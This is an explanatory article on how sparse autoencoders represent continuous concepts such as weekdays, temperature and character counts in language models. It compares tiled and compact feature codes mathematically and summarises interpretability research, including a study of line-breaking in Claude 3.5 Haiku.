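# How sparse autoencoders represent continuous concepts: many selective features or a few that reconstruct jointly

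## Sparse autoencoders and concepts that vary continuously

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model, to split that activity into parts that a person can inspect and label. The method is based on the assumption that a model stores each concept as one straight direction. But many concepts, such as temperature or the time of year, vary continuously. Language models tend to represent these concepts as curves, which an SAE must reconstruct from straight directions. It can use many narrow features, each covering a small part of the curve, or a few broad ones that make sense only when read together.

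### Directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Between two layers, the model's state at a token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries, so it is a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

Under the *linear representation hypothesis*, a network represents each concept as a direction in this space, and the coefficient along that direction gives the concept's strength. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current form of the claim to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022. The intuition is older. In word embeddings from 2013, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman".

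The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, which covers every concept a network uses, and a weak version, which covers only some. The weak version has plenty of support. Lee and colleagues list sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude and longitude of places among the concepts found to be represented linearly. They also list evidence against the strong version, including circular representations of days and months and spiral representations of numbers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version almost certainly false for transformer language models, but still defends linear methods because some concepts follow a direction well enough over a useful range.

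A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are *nearly* perpendicular. If only a few concepts are present at any one token, a model can therefore represent more concepts than it has dimensions, with a little interference between them. Researchers call this superposition. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, point out that superposition would also explain why simple linear probes work, because when interference is low, ordinary regression can recover one concept from a vector that represents several.

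### What an SAE computes

An SAE tries to undo the packing. Given an activation vector x, its encoder computes one number per feature, and its decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and each column of D is the decoder direction of one feature. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero and keeps the rest positive, so features can only add to the reconstruction. The dictionary has many more features than the input vector has dimensions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 and 65,536 features on 4,096-dimensional vectors from Llama, most with a target of 64 to 256 active features per token.

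Training minimises a loss with two terms, which Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write as

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(z) measures the amount of activity in the code, either as the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty) or as the number of active features (L0). Bhalla and colleagues also fix every decoder direction at length one. Without a constraint like this, an SAE could lower the L1 penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to match.

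The common variants differ mainly in how they keep the code sparse:

- With ReLU and an L1 penalty, the encoder turns negative values into zeros, and the penalty pushes small positive ones down to zero as well.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and outputs zero below it.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values on each input and discards the rest.
- A BatchTopK SAE applies the budget to a whole batch, so that one input may use more than k features and another fewer, with k as the average.
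- A Matryoshka SAE trains nested slices of its dictionary (say the first eighth, quarter and half, then all of it) to reconstruct the input on their own, with a rule such as BatchTopK for the sparsity itself.

None of these losses contains a term for shape. If one SAE reconstructs a circle from four features and another uses forty, their losses differ only through reconstruction error and sparsity.

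### Circles, bent lines and helices

Suppose a model stored temperature along one direction, with a larger coefficient for a hotter day. The coefficient already represents the strength of the concept, so a small value could mean a cold day or a passing mention of the weather. Modell and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by splitting each concept's contribution into a non-negative number for how present the concept is and a unit vector whose direction changes with the concept's value. The ordinary linear hypothesis is the special case in which the unit vector stays fixed.

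Days of the week fit a straight scale even less well. Sunday has to lie close to both Saturday and Monday, but a scale from Monday to Sunday puts Sunday and Monday at opposite ends.

Bhalla and colleagues examined the shapes by giving Llama-3.1-8B templated sentences that differed mainly in one value, such as the outdoor temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 19 and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. Days of the week formed a circle, temperatures a curved line with two ends, and years a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had already found numbers on a generalised helix in three mid-sized language models, and their interventions linked it causally to how those models add and subtract.

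Such a curved, low-dimensional shape is called a *manifold* in this literature. Its *intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it. Its *embedding dimension* is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it.

| Shape | Example | Intrinsic dimension | Embedding dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ray | a concept that is only more or less present | 1 | 1 |
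| Bent line | temperature | 1 | 2 or more |
| Circle | days of the week | 1 | 2 |
| Helix | years | 1 | 3 |

These numbers are for ideal shapes, and real activations are messier. When Modell and colleagues plotted the weekday and month loops of the language model Mistral 7B in three dimensions, both loops also varied along the third dimension, which earlier two-dimensional plots had hidden. The embedding dimension of a real manifold therefore depends on how much of the leftover variation one treats as noise. Bhalla and colleagues say they use the word "manifold" partly by convention and "partly hope", since nobody has established that these point clouds meet the strict mathematical definition.

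A token rarely involves one concept alone. For a sentence about a 95-degree Tuesday, one would expect the activation to contain a point on the temperature curve plus a point on the weekday circle, plus whatever else the sentence is about. Bhalla and colleagues turn this into a general model, an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ

Each term is a point on one manifold, and the number s of manifolds active at once is small compared with the total number. If every manifold is a ray, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Superposition occurs when the manifolds' embedding dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the activation space. Bhalla and colleagues use the model to give exact definitions and do not claim that networks obey it.

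Researchers dispute whether the best-known example, the circle formed by the days of the week, is continuous. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) noted that the seven days cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between. But when they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday", the activations moved towards Sunday, and "very late" moved them towards Tuesday, as expected if the circle represents continuous time.

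Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test with clock times in Llama-3.1-8B and found the same slide, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the points about as far. The researchers also pushed the activation halfway round the circle to the next day and asked the model for the hour of a train. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02. An equal push along the direction that separates "late" from "early", which lies outside the plane of the circle, changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either, because activations for "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the ring.

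Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekday circle is better described as seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. Their evidence seems to support this. If there are only seven states, then seven features, one per day, describe the model faithfully without fragmenting a continuous concept. The result may not carry over to temperature or hue, because weekdays are discrete. Gupta and colleagues leave truly continuous concepts, such as colour, to later work.

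### Why such shapes arise

One explanation for why a model might use many dimensions for a one-dimensional concept is that a curve lets the next layer read out more functions of the concept's value. The next layer reads an activation largely through linear projections. If the value is stored along a straight segment, a linear projection can read out only the value itself, scaled and shifted. Modell and colleagues observe that if the curve also bends into directions that carry the square of the value, its cube and so on, a linear projection can read out any polynomial up to the highest power included. In their construction, polynomials of order p take p + 2 dimensions.

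They also ask whether distance along the curve corresponds to distance in the concept. Their theorem says the two are proportional if each value of the concept has its own point on the curve and if, for nearby values, cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) falls in a regular way as the values move apart. They tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. The order along the curve matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but recent years lay further apart than early ones. When they measured time as the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, the correlation between the two kinds of distance reached 0.99. For a text-embedding model, the correlation was 0.97 for dates of the year, and the agreement was weaker for colours. These results need careful interpretation, because the test depends on guessing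 the right scale, and they tried the logarithm only after the plain calendar had failed.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the shapes from the training text alone. How often two month names turn up near each other depends, to a good approximation, only on how many months lie between them. April stands to May as October to November. They call this translation symmetry. Simple word-embedding models learn the main patterns of variation in the table of such co-occurrence counts, and for a table with this symmetry the patterns are sine and cosine waves around the year. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, as it roughly does, the size of the nth wave is proportional to

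1 / √(1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off. The once-a-year wave (n = 1) is the largest, and its sine and cosine together make a circle. The faster waves are smaller and add ripples. Historical years do not wrap round, so the same argument gives an open, rippled curve.

Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics of the English Wikipedia, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order. They left out May because it has other meanings. They attribute the result to other words that also vary with the season. For example, "ski" often appears near "December" and "beach" near "August", and a few such words are enough to put the months back in order.

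The proofs cover only word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues show that the predicted shapes also fit large language models, but they have no theory of how context alters those shapes. The statistical account is compatible with the one based on usefulness, since statistics could produce a shape that later layers use. But the statistical account gives one point per word and does not by itself imply that a model uses the stretch between two points, so it is consistent with the finding of Gupta and colleagues.

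### Twelve months, two codes

Suppose the months lie on a clean circle. An SAE could represent them with twelve features, one per month, an arrangement called tiling. Each feature's decoder direction would point at its month, only one feature would be active at a time, and a reader could quickly label the January feature from the texts that activate it.

The alternative, compact capture, uses a small group of shared features as coordinates. For months, one coordinate could run from winter to summer, with January at −1 and July at +1, and another from spring to autumn, with April at −1 and October at +1. Together, the two values identify every month. A researcher who reads only 0.5 on the winter–summer coordinate cannot tell May from September, because both months have that value, but the spring–autumn coordinate is −0.87 for May and +0.87 for September. Since SAE activations cannot be negative,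 an SAE may need an extra feature or two to represent the months this way.

The shared group uses fewer dictionary features than a set of tiles, and it can represent the difference between May 3 and May 20 without adding any, whereas the tiles would need more. However, nearly every mention of a month activates several of the group's features at once, and none of them has a satisfactory label.

A plot of a feature's activation against the value of the concept, which neuroscientists call a *tuning curve*, shows the difference. The curve of the "January" feature has a single spike, and the curve of a feature for the summer half of a coordinate has a broad hump over half the year. A feature's *selectivity* is how narrow a range of values it responds to, so the "January" feature is highly selective and the summer feature is not.

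Highly selective features are easy to label, but it is also easy to read too much into their labels. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a feature at one end of the temperature curve labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another at the opposite end with a label about extreme heat. Each label is accurate for its part of the curve, but neither shows that the model has a temperature scale with the two at opposite ends.

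Much of the disagreement over whether SAEs "capture" such a scale comes from running together three different properties.

Reconstruction error is averaged over all kinds of text. Bhalla and colleagues restricted their main analysis to SAEs that explain more than 85% of the variance in activations, but an SAE could meet that threshold and still lose most of the month circle, because months make up so little of ordinary text.

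A concept's features preserve its geometry jointly. If the reconstruction error is small on the month inputs themselves, the activations and decoder directions must together preserve the circle of months, because the decoder rebuilds the inputs from the code by a fixed linear map. The activations alone may not preserve it. If twelve features each respond to a different month, with equal strength and no overlap, the code for January is exactly as far from the code for February as from the code for July, and only the decoder directions contain the calendar order. When features for neighbouring months overlap, the activations begin to carry the order as well.

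Good reconstruction does not guarantee that the geometry is visible in individual features, which is a much stronger requirement. Someone who inspects the dictionary one feature at a time will find a "January" feature under tiling and a feature that loosely tracks summer under compact capture, but will not see a circle in either case.

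## A circle in the plane: both solutions worked out

A circle is the simplest shape that no single direction can represent, and both codes can be worked out for it by hand. Suppose a concept's activations lie evenly on a circle of radius 1 in a plane, with no other concept present. Each input is then a point x = (cos θ, sin θ), which an SAE must reconstruct using unit-length decoder directions and nonnegative latent activations. The results for both codes come from trigonometry rather than published measurements, and they describe the best possible codes, which training may not find.

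### Four shared features or a ring of tiles

The compact code has four features, whose decoder directions point right, left, up and down. The SAE reconstructs the point at 30 degrees by adding 0.87 of "right" and 0.50 of "up". For the point at 150 degrees, it uses "left" instead of "right". Two features are active at almost every angle, and the reconstruction is exact. The L1 penalty is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which ranges from 1 on an axis to 1.41 halfway between two axes and averages 4/π, or about 1.27. An ordinary ReLU encoder can compute these activations exactly, since the "right" activation is cos θ with its negative values set to zero.

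An SAE could represent the circle with fewer than four features, but the mean L1 norm of its activations would be higher. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reach every point, with a mean L1 norm of at least 1.65. Two are enough if the decoder's learned offset moves the starting point to (−1, −1), because the whole circle then lies above it and to its right, but the L1 norm then averages 2. The offset also applies to every token, so in a real model, where most tokens do not involve the concept, both features would have to stay active on those tokens to cancel it.

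A tiling spaces n features equally round the circle, and each takes the arc within h = π/n of its own direction. If only one feature may be active, the best it can do for a point at angle φ from its direction is to project the point onto that direction. The activation is cos φ and the squared error is sin²φ. Averaged over the arc,

mean squared error = 1/2 − sin(2h)/(4h)

The error is 0.18 for four features, 0.050 for eight and 0.006 for 24. When the number of features, n, is large, the error is close to 3.3/n², so doubling n cuts it to about a quarter but never to zero.

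If two neighbouring tiles may be active together, they can rebuild every point between them exactly, and the mean L1 cost is

mean L1 cost = tan(h)/h

For n = 4 this gives 1.27, because four tiles with two active at a time are the compact code. The value falls to 1.05 for eight features and 1.006 for 24. Reaching a point along two perpendicular directions is like walking along two sides of a city block instead of straight across, and the extra distance almost disappears when the two directions are nearly parallel.

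With either penalty at a weight of 0.1, the losses compare as follows:

| Code | Features | Active at once | Squared error | Loss with L1 | Loss with L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.200 |
| Tiles, two neighbours active | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.200 |
| Tiles, two neighbours active | 24 | 2 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.200 |
| Tiles, one active | 4 | 1 | 0.182 | 0.272 | 0.282 |
| Tiles, one active | 8 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.147 | 0.150 |
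| Tiles, one active | 24 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.105 | 0.106 |

### Which code each penalty favours

Under L1, tiling has a slightly lower loss than the joint solution. No exact code can have a loss below 0.100, so tiling can reduce the loss by at most 0.027, and eight features already reduce it by 0.022.

The saving is even smaller in a real SAE. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an L1 penalty pulls every active feature towards zero. On this circle, a feature that points straight at its input has an activation of 0.95 instead of 1, because z = 0.95 minimises (1 − z)² + 0.1z. The shrinkage lowers the loss of both codes and reduces the largest possible saving to about 0.025.

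The encoder also adds error to the tiled code, though not to the compact one. In the exact two-neighbour code, a tile's activation peaks sharply at its own angle, but a linear map followed by ReLU can produce only the rounded top of a cosine. If eight ReLU features each respond up to 45 degrees on either side of their own direction, their error is at least about 0.009, which cuts the saving from 0.022 to 0.013.

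Under an L0 penalty of 0.1 per active feature, the compact code has a loss of 0.200 on almost every input. A tiling with one active feature has a loss of 0.100 plus its reconstruction error, so it does better once that error is below 0.100. This takes six tiles, which give a total loss of 0.187, compared with 0.222 for five. If the penalty is lowered to 0.01 per feature, it takes 19 tiles. An L0 penalty pushes towards features that exclude one another, because letting two neighbouring tiles overlap doesn't reduce the loss as it does under L1.

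A TopK SAE has no penalty term, so its loss is the squared error alone. With k = 2, extra tiles don't help, because four features already bring the error to zero. A finer tiling would do slightly worse, since a tile would need one set of encoder weights when it pairs with its left neighbour and another when it pairs with its right. With k = 1, the compact code is impossible, so the SAE has to tile, and every additional tile lowers the error.

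*AbsTopK* (2025) derives the common activation functions from the penalties, each as a single step of a standard algorithm for penalised reconstruction. ReLU comes from the L1 penalty, and JumpReLU and TopK come from L0. JumpReLU SAEs should therefore behave as the L0 column of the table describes, and the behaviour of TopK SAEs should depend mostly on whether k is at least the shape's embedding dimension.

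### Training on one shape at a time

Researchers were asking why networks tile before SAEs became a standard tool for language models. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Chris Olah and Josh Batson note that a vision network used about ten neurons for curves in different orientations, when two, for the sine and cosine of the angle, might have been enough. They built a toy version of the problem. A small network had to restore a large set of inputs arranged round a circle. For each example they drew a random angle θ and a strength m, and the input at angle φ received

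m · cos((φ − θ)/ℓ)

if it lay close enough to θ, and zero otherwise. The length scale ℓ sets how wide the bump is, and so how finely the network has to tell positions apart. As they varied ℓ, they saw what they called "emergent discretization", in which the network represents a continuous circle through discrete units.

Olah and Batson describe the results as extremely preliminary and suspect that the discretization at the smallest length scale may be an optimization failure. Their network learned its own layout for the circle, while an SAE has to work with the layout the model already has, so the toy model bears more on why a model might break up a continuous concept than on why an SAE would. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) later reported that, in a full-scale language model, families of sparse features similarly divide up the curve on which the model represents character counts.

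The experiment closest to the circle calculation is by Michaud and colleagues, who trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle and plotted the solutions with 4, 8 and 24 features. The decoder directions spread around the circle, and each feature was active on its own arc, which was shorter when there were more features. Adding features reduced the total loss only slightly, but the loss kept falling until dozens of features represented the circle.

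This fits the arithmetic quite well. The ideal code with 24 features already achieves 98% of the L1 saving, so adding more features gains little. That small gain was still enough to bring extra features into use, because the training data contained a single shape and they had nothing else to represent. If the data had also included rarer concepts, using those features to represent them might well have reduced the loss more.

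Michaud and colleagues then moved to hollow hyperspheres, which are sets of points at distance 1 from the origin in a space of higher dimension. Each run took 12,000 steps with 2,048 points per step, and the L1 weight for the ReLU SAEs was 0.1. The higher-dimensional spheres absorbed at least 10,000 features with no plateau in sight. Between 100 and 10,000 features, the loss in dimensions 6 to 8 fell roughly as

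L(n) ∝ n^(−0.05)

An exponent of 0.05 is tiny. It means that a hundred times as many features lower the loss by about 21%.

These spheres take many more features than a circle because tiling can reduce the loss by more, and the reduction comes more slowly as features are added. In eight dimensions, the compact code has sixteen features (two per axis), and its mean L1 norm is 2.33, which exceeds the ideal of 1 by nearly five times as much as the circle's does. Halving the spacing between tiles takes twice as many features on a circle and 2⁷, or 128, times as many on the seven-dimensional surface of this sphere. The loss cannot fall indefinitely, though, because at an L1 weight of 0.1 no code for points at distance 1 from the origin can have a loss below 0.0975.

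All of these shapes are hollow. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, the tiling stopped. The loss curves flattened at about 2d features, where d is the dimension of the space the shape occupies. They found the same plateau for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and JumpReLU SAEs with a tanh-based sparsity penalty. Michaud and colleagues take this to mean that the SAE has learned a basis with one feature for each direction along each axis, which for a circle is the four-feature code. They infer this mainly from where the curves flatten, but it is hard to think of another reason for the number to be 2d.

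They were less sure about shapes with ripples, which bend slightly into many further dimensions. In a note on multidimensional concepts in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah gives a reason to expect such shapes. Neighbouring points on a plain circle are nearly parallel vectors, so a network that has to distinguish them may bend the circle into more dimensions than its topology requires. Apparent noise outside the first few principal components might then be essential to the geometry.

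Adding ripples to the circle increases the compact code's sparsity penalty. Suppose the ripple is a second wave, half as large, that goes round twice as fast in two new dimensions. The embedding dimension is then 4, so the compact code needs eight features, with four active at a time. Its mean L1 norm rises from 1.27 to 1.91, while the limit of the tiling code's L1 norm for very fine tiles rises only from 1 to 1.12. At a penalty weight of 0.1, tiling could now reduce the loss by up to 0.079, nearly three times as much as on the plain circle. An L0 penalty would count four active features for the compact code on almost every input, and a TopK SAE needs k = 4 to use that code. These comparisons assume a constant radius, and if variation in radius is what prevents tiling, it may prevent it for rippled shapes as well.

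### Why the radius matters

In Olah's 2024 note, the radius stands for intensity, so a stronger concept is the same vector scaled up. Modell and colleagues similarly separate how present a concept is from which value it has. A circular concept therefore fills a ring or a disc when its intensity varies, and forms a hollow circle only when its intensity is constant. Michaud and colleagues call the varied radius more realistic, citing Olah's note and the variation in radius that Engels, Michaud and colleagues had seen in real activations. They also consider the early plateau the strongest argument against the worry that SAEs waste most of their features on tiling.

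They do not derive the plateau. A likely explanation lies in how ReLU and JumpReLU decide whether a feature is active. Such a feature has a fixed threshold t, and for an input at radius r and angle φ from the feature's direction, it is active when

r · cos φ > t

The width of the arc therefore depends on the radius. A feature that responds within 15 degrees of its direction at radius 1 has a threshold of 0.97. At radius 2 it responds within 61 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it is silent. Lowering the threshold so that the feature is narrow at radius 0.5 only moves the problem outwards:

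| Threshold | Half-width at radius 0.5 | At radius 1 | At radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | silent | 15° | 61° |
| 0.48 | 15° | 61° | 76° |
| 0 | 90° | 90° | 90° |

Twelve features with a threshold of 0.97 tile the circle at radius 1, with one active at almost every angle. At radius 2, four or five are active at every angle, and at radius 0.5 none are.

The activations are wrong as well as the widths. A ReLU feature outputs the amount by which its input exceeds the threshold, multiplied by a gain. For a point straight ahead at radius 1, the excess is only 0.034, so the feature needs a gain of about 29 to output 1. At radius 2 in the same direction, it then outputs 30 instead of 2. A JumpReLU feature avoids this error because it outputs its full input once the input passes the threshold. But at radius 2, four or five overlapping features would still add up to a vector about three times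 too long.

Only a threshold of zero makes a feature active on the same arc at every radius, and its activation is then proportional to the radius, as reconstruction requires. The arc is half the circle, so the features are broad, and four of them reconstruct the whole ring without error. If this explanation is right, the SAEs of Michaud and colleagues learned the compact code because narrow thresholded features do not work across a fourfold range of intensities, and the result has little to do with any general preference for compactness. A concept whose intensity hardly varies could still be tiled with narrow features.

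A theorem by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, supports the geometric half of this argument. It states that a single ReLU feature can be active on all of one set of points and on none of the rest only if the convex hulls of the two groups do not meet. The convex hull of a set is the smallest shape without dents that contains it. An arc of a hollow circle, without its end points, meets this condition because one straight line can cut it off. A 30-degree slice of a ring does not, because straight lines between other parts of the ring run through the slice, but two ReLU features can pick out the slice as the region where both are active.

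In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with distance from the origin. They trained SAEs with 128 features on clusters of points in a plane, some further from the origin than others, and scored how well the best features matched each cluster. A score of 1 meant that a feature was active on every point in the cluster and on no others. ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 for a cluster far from the origin, but never above 0.5 for a closer cluster that no straight line could separate from the rest. The data were separate clusters rather than a continuous ring, but the features failed for the same reason, which is that each feature's boundary is a straight line at a fixed distance from the origin.

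Zhang and colleagues call TopK a "relative" activation and ReLU an "absolute" one, because whether a TopK feature is active depends on the other features' scores. If no bias interferes, doubling the input doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Hindupur and colleagues describe the region where a TopK feature is active as a union of pyramids whose corner lies at the origin, or at the encoder's learned offset if there is one. A tile that extends 15 degrees to either side at radius 1 can therefore keep that angular width at every radius, and its activation grows in proportion to the radius.

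So a TopK SAE with k = 1 could tile a ring that a thresholded SAE could not. Michaud and colleagues trained no TopK SAEs, so we shouldn't assume that the plateau they found also occurs in TopK SAEs. Training TopK SAEs on the same ring with k = 1 and then k = 2 would take little compute and would directly test whether thresholds cause the plateau. If they do, the loss at k = 1 should keep falling well beyond four features, and the loss at k = 2 should flatten at about four.

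Hindupur and colleagues' results give some support to the prediction for larger budgets. When they allowed many active features on the clusters in the plane, the TopK SAE reached a clearly lower error than the other types. They attribute this to a solution that used two features as perpendicular axes for all the data, which they regard as a defect because neither feature corresponds to any one cluster. That the SAE needed only two features instead of four suggests that the learned offset made separate features for the negative directions unnecessary. A TopK SAE can use the offset this way without being penalized, because it has no L1 penalty.

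They also tested values of k that were too small. In a 128-dimensional space they generated five solid clusters that occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, and trained SAEs with 512 features. The TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once k exceeded the cluster's dimension, which for the 6-dimensional cluster happened at k = 8. On a circle, a k below the embedding dimension adds little error if there are enough tiles, and 24 tiles reduce the error to 0.006. In 14 or more dimensions, 512 features are far too few to tile a cluster, so an SAE whose k is too small reconstructs it badly. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs did better on this data because they could activate more features for the larger clusters. A TopK SAE activates the same number of features on every input, including inputs that mix several shapes, which Bhalla and colleagues test separately.

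## Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In a working language model, unlike in the experiments on single shapes, a continuous concept competes for features with everything else the model represents. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters since the last line break. They described this count both as a family of narrow features and as a curve, so we can compare the two descriptions on the same computation.

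### The line-breaking task

Much of the text that language models learn from, such as old emails, source code and court rulings, breaks its lines at a fixed width. To predict such text, a model has to predict a newline whenever the next word would not fit. A person can see the space left on a line, but the model receives only token numbers, which don't include how many characters each token has. So it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

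Gurnee and colleagues use a sentence about chemical elements as their running example. Lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters with its space, so the model predicts a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so the model writes it.

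To test Haiku systematically, the researchers removed all newlines from a varied collection of prose and inserted new ones at word boundaries, with maximum line widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. Haiku adapted to every width and, by the third line, predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

The dictionary was a crosscoder with 10 million features. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE whose features span several layers of the model instead of one. Its encoder works much like that of a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE.

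### Ten features for 150 positions

The researchers grouped tokens by their character count and plotted each feature's average activation against it. Ten features had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. Each responds to one range of counts, and the ranges overlap, so that two features are active at most positions. On the word "called" in the example, one of the active features responds at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at roughly 45 to 65. (The ranges are only approximate, since the count at "called" is 42.)

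Two overlapping features can specify a position much more precisely than their widths suggest. Suppose one feature's activation rises from zero at 35 characters to a peak at 45 and falls back to zero at 55, and a second feature's does the same between 45 and 65. If the first is at half its peak, the count could be 40 or 50. The second is zero at 40 and at half its peak at 50, so the two activations together determine the count.

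When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from these ten features alone, the reconstruction closely followed the true averages for all 150 counts, with slight kinks near the features' directions. The features form the tiled code with two neighbours active, which had the lowest L1 penalty on the ideal circle.

The counts occupy about six dimensions, so a compact code with two features per axis would need twelve features, which is more than the ten tiles. We therefore can't tell from the number of features which code the crosscoder learned. But the compact code would have about six features active on almost every token, while the tiling has two or three. A sparsity penalty should therefore favour tiling more strongly here than on a plain circle, as the arithmetic for the rippled circle suggested.

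Intensity varies little, which may also help, since narrow features with fixed thresholds depend on stable intensity. Every token in a wrapped line has a character count, and the average vectors for different counts have similar lengths. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the length of an individual token's vector as the model's confidence in its count. If that length varied several-fold from token to token, this explanation would be doubtful.

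The tuning curves also widen along the line, so features for later positions cover longer ranges. Dictionaries of three sizes produced very similar curves, including the widening. Gurnee and colleagues call this division of the manifold "canonical" and suggest that the start of the line anchors it. They take the consistency across dictionaries as evidence against the worry that a larger dictionary would cut a manifold into ever finer pieces.

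There was some feature splitting, but by line width. Three features responded at about 20 to 45 characters. One was active at every line width, another was more active on wide lines, and the third was more active close to the line's limit.

### The comparison with place cells

Place cells are neurons in the mammalian brain that fire when an animal is in a particular place. On a straight track, different cells respond to different stretches, and an observer can work out the animal's position from which cells fire and how strongly. Neuroscientists call this kind of joint representation a population code.

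Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten count features to place cells on such a track. They compare the features that respond to the number of characters left in the line to boundary cells, which fire at particular distances from a wall. The widening also resembles animals' neural responses to number, which become broader for larger numbers.

They say the analogy is imperfect. One difference is that a place cell is a physical part of the brain, while the ten count features belong to the crosscoder, which the researchers trained to be sparse. The activations it reconstructs represent the count in about six dimensions. The features' ten narrow tuning curves are therefore weak evidence that Haiku itself divides a line into ten ranges.

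The model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, are better evidence that it uses a population code. Several of them respond to different, overlapping ranges of the space left in a line, and they are part of Haiku regardless of which dictionary is trained on it.

### The count as a curve

A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.985. The probe could fit this well whether Haiku stores the count along a straight line or along a curve that advances steadily in one direction while bending in others.

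Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations of tokens at each character count from 1 to 150, then applied principal component analysis to the averages. The first six components captured 95% of the variance. The averages form one continuous curve, which looks like a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three.

The 95% figure applies to the averages, and individual tokens are noisier. A classifier trained to pick the right count from 150 options had a root mean squared error of 5 characters.

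Next they tested whether the model uses this subspace. In one experiment, they set the leading components to zero at a single early layer and, as a control, did the same to a random subspace of equal dimension. Removing the leading components had a large effect on the model's prediction loss only where the next token was a newline.

In the other experiment, they changed the apparent character count in the aluminum sentence. They subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for a different count, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring early layers. Making this swap only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

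A subspace could also contain other concepts in superposition, and deleting it would then damage those too. Gurnee and colleagues think this is less likely here because the count is active on so many tokens, which leaves little room for other concepts. The selective effect on newlines supports their view.

### Why the curve ripples

A model that counts to 150 has to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. If the counts lay on a single straight line, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1, and transformers rescale activation vectors as they process them, which squeezes the long ones together. Giving each count its own dimension would keep the counts apart but would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise between the two.

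The compromise produces a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing, after the oscillation that follows a sharp peak in signal processing. Vectors for neighbouring counts point in similar directions, those for more distant counts point in somewhat opposite directions, and those for counts even further apart have positive similarity again. The researchers found this pattern in the average activations, the probes and the decoder directions of the ten features.

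They explain it with a toy model in which the counts lie on a closed circle. Ideally, each count would be similar to its close neighbours and perpendicular to all others, which takes as many dimensions as there are counts. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps a constant and the two slowest waves round the circle, each with a sine and a cosine. If the ideal peak is very narrow, the waves have nearly equal weight, and the similarity between two counts separated by an angle θ is

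(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This equals 1 at 0 degrees, falls to 0 at 72 degrees and −0.25 at 108 degrees, then rises to 0.20 at 180 degrees, on the opposite side of the circle. Adding a few slow waves to form a single narrow peak always leaves smaller bumps elsewhere, and in space those bumps are the ripples.

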